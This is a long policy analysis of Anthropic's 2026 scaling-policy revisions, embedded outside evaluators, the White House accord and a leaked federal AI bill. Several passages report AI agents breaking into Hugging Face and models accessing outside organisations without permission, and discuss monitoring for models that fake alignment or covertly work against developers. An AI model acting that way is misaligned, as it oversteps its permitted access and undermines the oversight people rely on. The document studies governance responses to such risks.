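On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP), Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop training or deploying models whenever it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. No American state had yet required developers to halt dangerous work. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new kinds of public reporting. The change tests the race to the top in reverse, since rivals that follow a company when it tightens its policy may also follow when it loosens it. It also shows how much of a voluntary commitment remains in law after the company withdraws it.

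### How firm the promise had been

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about what the company gave up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, in which Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also describes the old pause commitments as implied.

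Version 2.2, the policy in force until February, was more explicit than that. Anthropic called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy also specified a training pause for models that needed ASL-3 security, but Anthropic had activated those protections in May 2025 and was unlikely to need that pause. For more dangerous models, Anthropic had promised to describe the necessary safeguards before training them, but it had not yet written most of those descriptions. It could also use its escape clause if a reckless rival developed such models first. "Implied" therefore fairly describes the pauses that still lay ahead, but not the whole policy.

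### What changed and what stayed

The main change in version 3.0 is that Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
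| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
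| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test models for dangerous behaviour | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

Anthropic had previously said that models that dramatically accelerate AI research would need at least RAND's level 4 security, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if rivals didn't adopt something similar, but now starts from a lower one, which it will raise only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

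Anthropic also removed its lower threshold for AI research, which a model would have reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Reaching the threshold would not have forced a pause, because it required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals. Karnofsky also says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the decision on Opus 4.6, which suggests that the decision did not prompt the rewrite.

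Several parts of the old policy remain in force. Besides the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. Changes to the policy still need approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and promises about rivals

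Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain in each report how dangerous the models are, how well its protections work and why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

The most unusual provision concerns models that Anthropic releases partly because rivals' models are dangerous too. Anthropic can release a model even if it decides that AI systems like its own create a high risk of catastrophe, as long as it also decides that withdrawing the model would barely reduce that risk. It must then say publicly that the total risk is high, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Both the board and the trust must approve the report. Under the old policy, Anthropic could do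 this only by invoking the escape clause.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticisms that don't reveal confidential information.

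The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It says it will try not to make goals easier just because it failed to reach them.

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
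- If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promise to match better safeguards makes the race to the top company policy. The two promises to delay are what remains of the pause commitment, and they apply when Anthropic would lose least by delaying. If Anthropic and one careless rival reached the same dangerous level of capability at the same time, neither promise would require Anthropic to stop.

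### Anthropic's assessment of its own theory

Anthropic says its RSP had two of the four effects the company had hoped for: stronger safeguards at Anthropic, and similar policies at other companies and in law. The other two, wider agreement about the risks and help from governments, mostly did not happen. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and found that it could run them at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters for content about biological weapons.

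It gives three reasons why the rest did not work out:

1. **The evidence of danger was ambiguous.** Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
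2. **Governments moved slowly.** Anthropic writes that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.
3. **No company could provide the strongest safeguards alone.** Anthropic cites RAND's finding that level 5 security, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

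Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The ambiguity of the tests explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others. It is a less convincing reason for dropping the pause commitment, since the old policy required Anthropic to assume the worst when it was unsure, which is how it came to activate ASL-3. The impossibility of the strongest safeguards is a better reason, but a pause commitment is supposed to apply in that situation. The underlying disagreement is about whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not. Anthropic thinks the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are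 blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the commitment before ever having to keep it.

### Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement

Karnofsky argues that the old thresholds were doing harm even before Anthropic reached them. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years it would have models needing protection against state attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. If staff decided that a model had crossed a threshold, they would seriously damage the company, and in his view the public would gain little. Karnofsky says this created enormous pressure to find that models were not dangerous enough to cross a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led anyone to an unreasonable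 decision, but he says he felt it himself.

This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment in which the company itself judges whether the condition has been met. The more the consequence would hurt the company, the stronger its incentive to decide that the condition has not been met. An outside judge could reduce that pressure without removing the consequence, though Karnofsky points out that few organisations have the necessary expertise and are free of conflicts of interest.

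He thinks a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His main example is the classifiers, whose effectiveness depended on dozens of decisions across the company. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. Security was a more mixed case, because staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required, and the focus on preventing theft of model weights may have distracted from more ordinary weaknesses. For the next level, staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope they had more time.

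Karnofsky accepts that the threat of embarrassment is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but thinks that more realistic goals may make up for this. Some early evidence supports him. By 2 April, Anthropic had launched the long-shot security projects on its Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on 6 October the company also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to find more than all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had been only moderately confident that it could do this. But Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and a company can finish many achievable projects while its overall risk rises.

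Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how the race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, and hoped strict wording would make them behave well. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to feel pressure to match the parts of that work that outsiders can see. On this view, a rival that copied version 3.0 word for word would achieve little if it then published a poor Risk Report.

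### The objections

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They still worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that had publicly promised to pause would face an outcry if it didn't, and pausing would send a credible warning. They doubt that a company would achieve the same effect by calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending the release.

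They also list things Anthropic could have promised without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They argue that if the real obstacle is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the danger its models added. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This is reasonable if they are right, but people who had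 believed the promise lost more when it was withdrawn.

Mowshowitz speaks for many of those people in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written on 1 April 2026. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he thinks is much better than quietly changing the policy just before a launch. But he argues that people relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He thinks breaking a promise does harm even when there is a good reason for it. He concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, so outsiders must decide whether to trust its leaders' judgement.

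Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that people should judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. But he concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint, since a company that gains trust by making a promise that sounds binding will lose some of that trust if it later invokes a right to revise the promise.

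Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's old escape clause applied when another developer crossed a threshold without proper safeguards, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross it first. That is mostly right, although Anthropic still promises to delay if it is far ahead of everyone else. If its lead is small or uncertain, nothing in the policy stops it from crossing the threshold first.

### Later revisions and a voluntary delay

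Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require a pause. It called this a clarification. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers, which makes reporting somewhat less dependent on management. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

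Version 3.4, from 8 July, narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled what researchers achieve but other sources of progress slowed so much that AI as a whole advanced no faster than before. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, which might not follow in such a case. But the threshold also determines when outside review is compulsory and when the promises to delay apply, so narrowing the definition weakens both. Anthropic also stopped giving all regular staff access to fully unredacted reports, and now guarantees access to at least 200 employees.

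In late November Anthropic did postpone the release of its next frontier model, by six weeks, to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

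The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a standing commitment to do so. But it is a much smaller step than the old policy could have required, since a company can postpone a release while continuing to train and use models internally. Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, though it was also under pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors at least did not treat a short delay as a disaster.

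### Did rivals follow Anthropic down?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They assumed that many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If governments and METR influenced the frameworks more than Anthropic did, as the evidence from Seoul suggests, Anthropic's retreat should have less effect than Williams and Freund feared.

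By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks. This doesn't look like a general retreat, although a longer document can still contain weaker promises. Legal deadlines explain the frameworks better than Anthropic's February decision does, and some of them may have appeared before that decision.

A weaker commitment at a rival would not prove that Anthropic had caused it, since SaferAI's researchers had already found some companies loosening theirs in 2025. Semafor reports that around the time of the change, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Google DeepMind could therefore have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic without copying it. The evidence of imitation would be stronger if a rival removed a halting condition after February and either cited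 version 3.0 or had staff who said Anthropic's decision was the reason.

In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in the structured way Risk Reports do. If others start publishing similar reports, it may again be hard to tell who influenced them. Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain much the same information as California's confidential summaries and the EU's Model Reports, so a company that already has to write those could publish a version even if Anthropic hadn't persuaded it to.

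### What the law had captured

No American law contained an equivalent of the pause commitment when Anthropic dropped it, 29 months after first making it. The withdrawal can't have caused this absence, because California and New York had already settled the wording of their laws, and Illinois later took most of its law from California's. The absence of such a law may instead have contributed to the withdrawal, since Anthropic gave slow government action as one of its reasons.

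The closest legal equivalent to the pause commitment is in the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed and which still bars it from proceeding with a model unless it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office may eventually have to decide whether a company can call a high risk acceptable because its rivals are creating the same risk. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the halting condition in the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed but nobody can enforce.

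The withdrawal matters most for Evan Hubinger's case for RSPs, which depended on governments turning them into binding rules. On that argument, a voluntary pause commitment had to last only until a government made it binding, and no government in the United States did.

Karnofsky's explanation is that legislators find it easier to require what developers already do. Developers were already publishing frameworks but had only promised to pause.

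Even if Anthropic had written the pause commitment into its compliance framework for California, which is legally enforceable, it could still have removed the commitment in February, as long as it published the change and its reasons. A legislature that wants a halting condition to remain in force after a company stops supporting it has to write the condition into the statute.

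## Embedded evaluators and the push for a federal law, autumn 2026

In September 2026, less than seven months after withdrawing its pause commitment, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI made the same promise almost immediately, and by the end of the month six companies had signed a White House accord that called for outside auditors. No earlier safety practice had spread so quickly. The promises were specific enough to compare with the companies' later actions and with the federal law that Anthropic proposed.

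### Three promises in September

Amodei made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that safety work had fallen behind the models' abilities. He wanted frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. He also wanted democratic governments and developers to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its chip export controls. A company could arrange only the evaluators on its own, and Anthropic did not wait for others to agree.

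The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's description of the job. Evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei also thought they would make voluntary agreements between companies work better. If two rivals agree to slow down, each needs to know that the other is keeping its word, and an outside evaluator working inside the company can check. Evaluators could also help with a problem Holden Karnofsky had described, that staff have a strong incentive to decide their own model is safe.

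Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 12 September. He agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* records. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to:

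1. monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

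| | Amodei's essay | Altman's reply | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ongoing and employee-like, covering training as well as models | Employee-level | No stated level |
| Independence | A third-party team | Independent evaluators | An independent auditor, but no common one that the government appoints |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | No terms | Auditors report to a board committee |
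| Sanctions | None | None | None |

Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is loose. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, show it a selection of records, send the results only to its own board, and plausibly claim to have met the Accord. That auditor would have nothing close to the ongoing, employee-like access of an embedded evaluator.

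The administration did not present the Accord as a step towards regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing", and Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the Accord's text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. It also commits the companies to meeting regularly to set standards but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, doesn't specify a testing method.

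### What Anthropic and OpenAI had delivered by December

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

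These terms were better than the ones Anthropic had first wanted. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report from earlier that week cited by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. METR therefore helped set the terms of the practice that Anthropic was offering as an example.

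Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator of frontier models must meet:

- enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned;
- economic and operational independence from the company;
- access that extends to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work;
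- freedom to publish its observations without prior restrictions.

Only some of Anthropic's evaluators meet the last condition. The company has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, since large banks get teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for the government, while Anthropic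 itself chose METR.

It is too early to know what the extra access will reveal. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it had already been publishing such reviews for a year. A smaller exercise gives some reason for optimism. In March, before any of the pledges, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

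OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; rules on using what employees say |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
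| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The rules on conversations with staff are the clearest departure from employee-like access. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

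Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

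Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first job on Amodei's list. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls that after Altman's pledge he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

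OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. If the Accord is now OpenAI's standard, it has replaced Altman's stronger pledge. A common standard can help when it improves safety at the companies doing the least, but this one also let OpenAI commit to less than it had already promised.

### Why the companies agreed so quickly

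Altman's reply is the clearest evidence so far of a rival matching Anthropic, because he responded to Amodei by name and adopted the same unusual standard of access. OpenAI's 2023 framework came three months after Anthropic's and had several other influences. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure in September 2026, much of it unrelated to Anthropic's example.

That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained access to outside organisations without permission. Amodei said his own position had hardened because of the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving in the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incidents therefore help to explain both Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's decision to match it.

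They also created a demand for outside investigators. On 28 July METR set out what access independent researchers might need after such an incident and how they should share their findings. It then investigated the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had some experience of outside scrutiny before Altman made his pledge. OpenAI came under further pressure in November, when California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

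Employees had also been pushing for a slower pace. In July more than 1,300 people from every American frontier developer signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* quotes the letter. The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that developers might have to pace progress. Two months later, the title of Amodei's essay used almost the same words. Some of the signatories worked at Anthropic, so the letter wasn't wholly independent of the company, but OpenAI's endorsement shows that it had accepted the general aim before Amodei's essay.

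After Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have accepted more outside evaluation even if Anthropic had stayed silent, but it probably would not have promised employee-level access so soon. Anthropic's example seems to have mattered most for the promise of employee-level access, which OpenAI has mostly not kept.

### The leaked draft bill

In mid-October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal law. Anthropic confirmed this on 16 October. The draft grew out of a policy framework the company published in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called that month for mandatory tests of the most serious dangers. He wrote in a June essay that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough".

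Under the draft, frontier developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly assess each developer. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the June framework would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

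Much of this resembles California's laws, and the draft also borrows from their wording. Anthropic's policy had helped make frameworks normal, California had made them a legal requirement, and Anthropic was now using California's text as a template for federal law.

The draft goes beyond SB 53 by letting the federal government stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

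1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The department establishes that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control.
3. It explains in detail why nothing short of restricting the model would prevent the catastrophe.
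4. It asks a federal judge in Washington for an order. The judge does not have to defer to the department and must consider the harm to the developer.

No other federal agency could halt a model. The draft takes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from SB 53, where they define which risks a company must plan for, and uses them to determine when the government may act. The department would have to show that a disaster was about to happen, whereas a company can reasonably plan for one that may be years away. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the department would have struggled to get an order based on that incident alone.

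The draft would also preempt, or override, state rules on frontier risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would replace most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and presumably the Illinois audit requirement.

### Objections to the draft and Anthropic's reply

The day after Anthropic confirmed the leak, Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He had not yet read the draft closely, but considered it unacceptable for a company that claims to promote safety to offer less than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had already introduced in the House in July.

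Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act because auditors would work continuously and have better access to information. But the draft gave officials almost no power to write further rules, and its emergency shutdown power was weaker than the Act's. Bullock was also surprised that it did not require auditors to hold a government licence. He expects that, without this requirement, auditors will compete for developers' business by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

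Calvin was much angrier, and argued that the law would leave people "less protected against catastrophic risks than we are under existing law". He pointed to two provisions. One appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model", and the other makes it very difficult for the federal government to order such a suspension. If both passed, a state court might no longer be able to use its general powers to stop an imminent danger, and a federal judge might not be able to act in time.

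In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, cited that statement against the draft. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in some places weaker than state law, for example on reporting deadlines and companies' internal use of models.

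Anthropic had reason to fear an unrestricted government power to stop its models. In June the government had used export controls to halt access to two of them for almost three weeks, and in February the Trump administration had barred the company from Pentagon contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. But the same limits also protect a developer whose model is dangerous.

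Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its June proposals in the form of a bill, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. Anthropic was still working out whether Amodei's newer ideas about pacing could become law. On the main criticisms he said:

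- **State laws.** Preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft already preserved state rules on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
- **Stopping a model.** Courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power is open to abuse, but the bar can't be so high that officials never use it. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety.
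- **The size of the harm.** Anthropic had taken the figures from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz objected that workplace dangers are ordinary, so a judge can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also noted that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. He would let the government stop a model immediately and give the developer a quick chance to challenge the decision in court.

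Cimino conceded a good deal, but only after outsiders had seen the text. If the draft had stayed private, legislators could have taken it as the most that a safety-focused company thought necessary. The race-to-the-top theory barely covers this danger. A developer with a reputation for caution can weaken a law as well as strengthen it, because a weak proposal looks more respectable from such a developer.

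### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the second part of his essay, with an outline for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
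2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or outside organisations that they license would test models. After a defined administrative process, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
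5. **Pacing.** The government would block training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposed no values.

The speed limit is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one with no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helps create the next. Without a careful definition of "much more capable", a company could avoid the wait by training its models in smaller steps.

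The pacing principle is essentially an if-then commitment to halt, except that a government agency would set the threshold and every frontier company would have to obey. Anthropic had withdrawn its own version in February, arguing that it would do little good for one company to stop alone. Asking for a law that stops everyone is consistent with that reasoning, though American legislators now have no working example from a developer to point to.

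| | Leaked draft | November essay | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Registered evaluators, with no licence | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Stopping a model | A federal judge, if a catastrophe is imminent | The government, if the risk is unacceptable | No specific power in the frontier laws |
| Speed of development | No limit | Waiting period and capability thresholds | No limit |
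| Relation between federal and state law | Overrides several kinds of state rule | States may go further in most areas | Not applicable |

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes the passage on state law where Amodei writes that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also says that obeying the law should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much force. He worries that any company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little, and gives Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as an example of writing one document for the state and another for real use.

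The essay therefore asks for a much stronger law than the draft did. But it is only an outline, and it won't be clear whether Anthropic's lobbying has changed until the company shows Congress a new text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December and a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January.

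### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Amodei announced several measures with the essay, which he called experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic is separately holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and says it fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

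Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker, the company now waits 14 days before using a new, more capable model to develop later ones, although it can use the model for safety work immediately. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the period Amodei wants Congress to impose. The shorter wait makes sense if a longer one would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but it means the company can't yet show legislators that 60 days is workable.

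By the time the essay appeared, rivals showed little sign of slowing down with Anthropic. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also gives rivals a good reason not to copy the delay.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's defence

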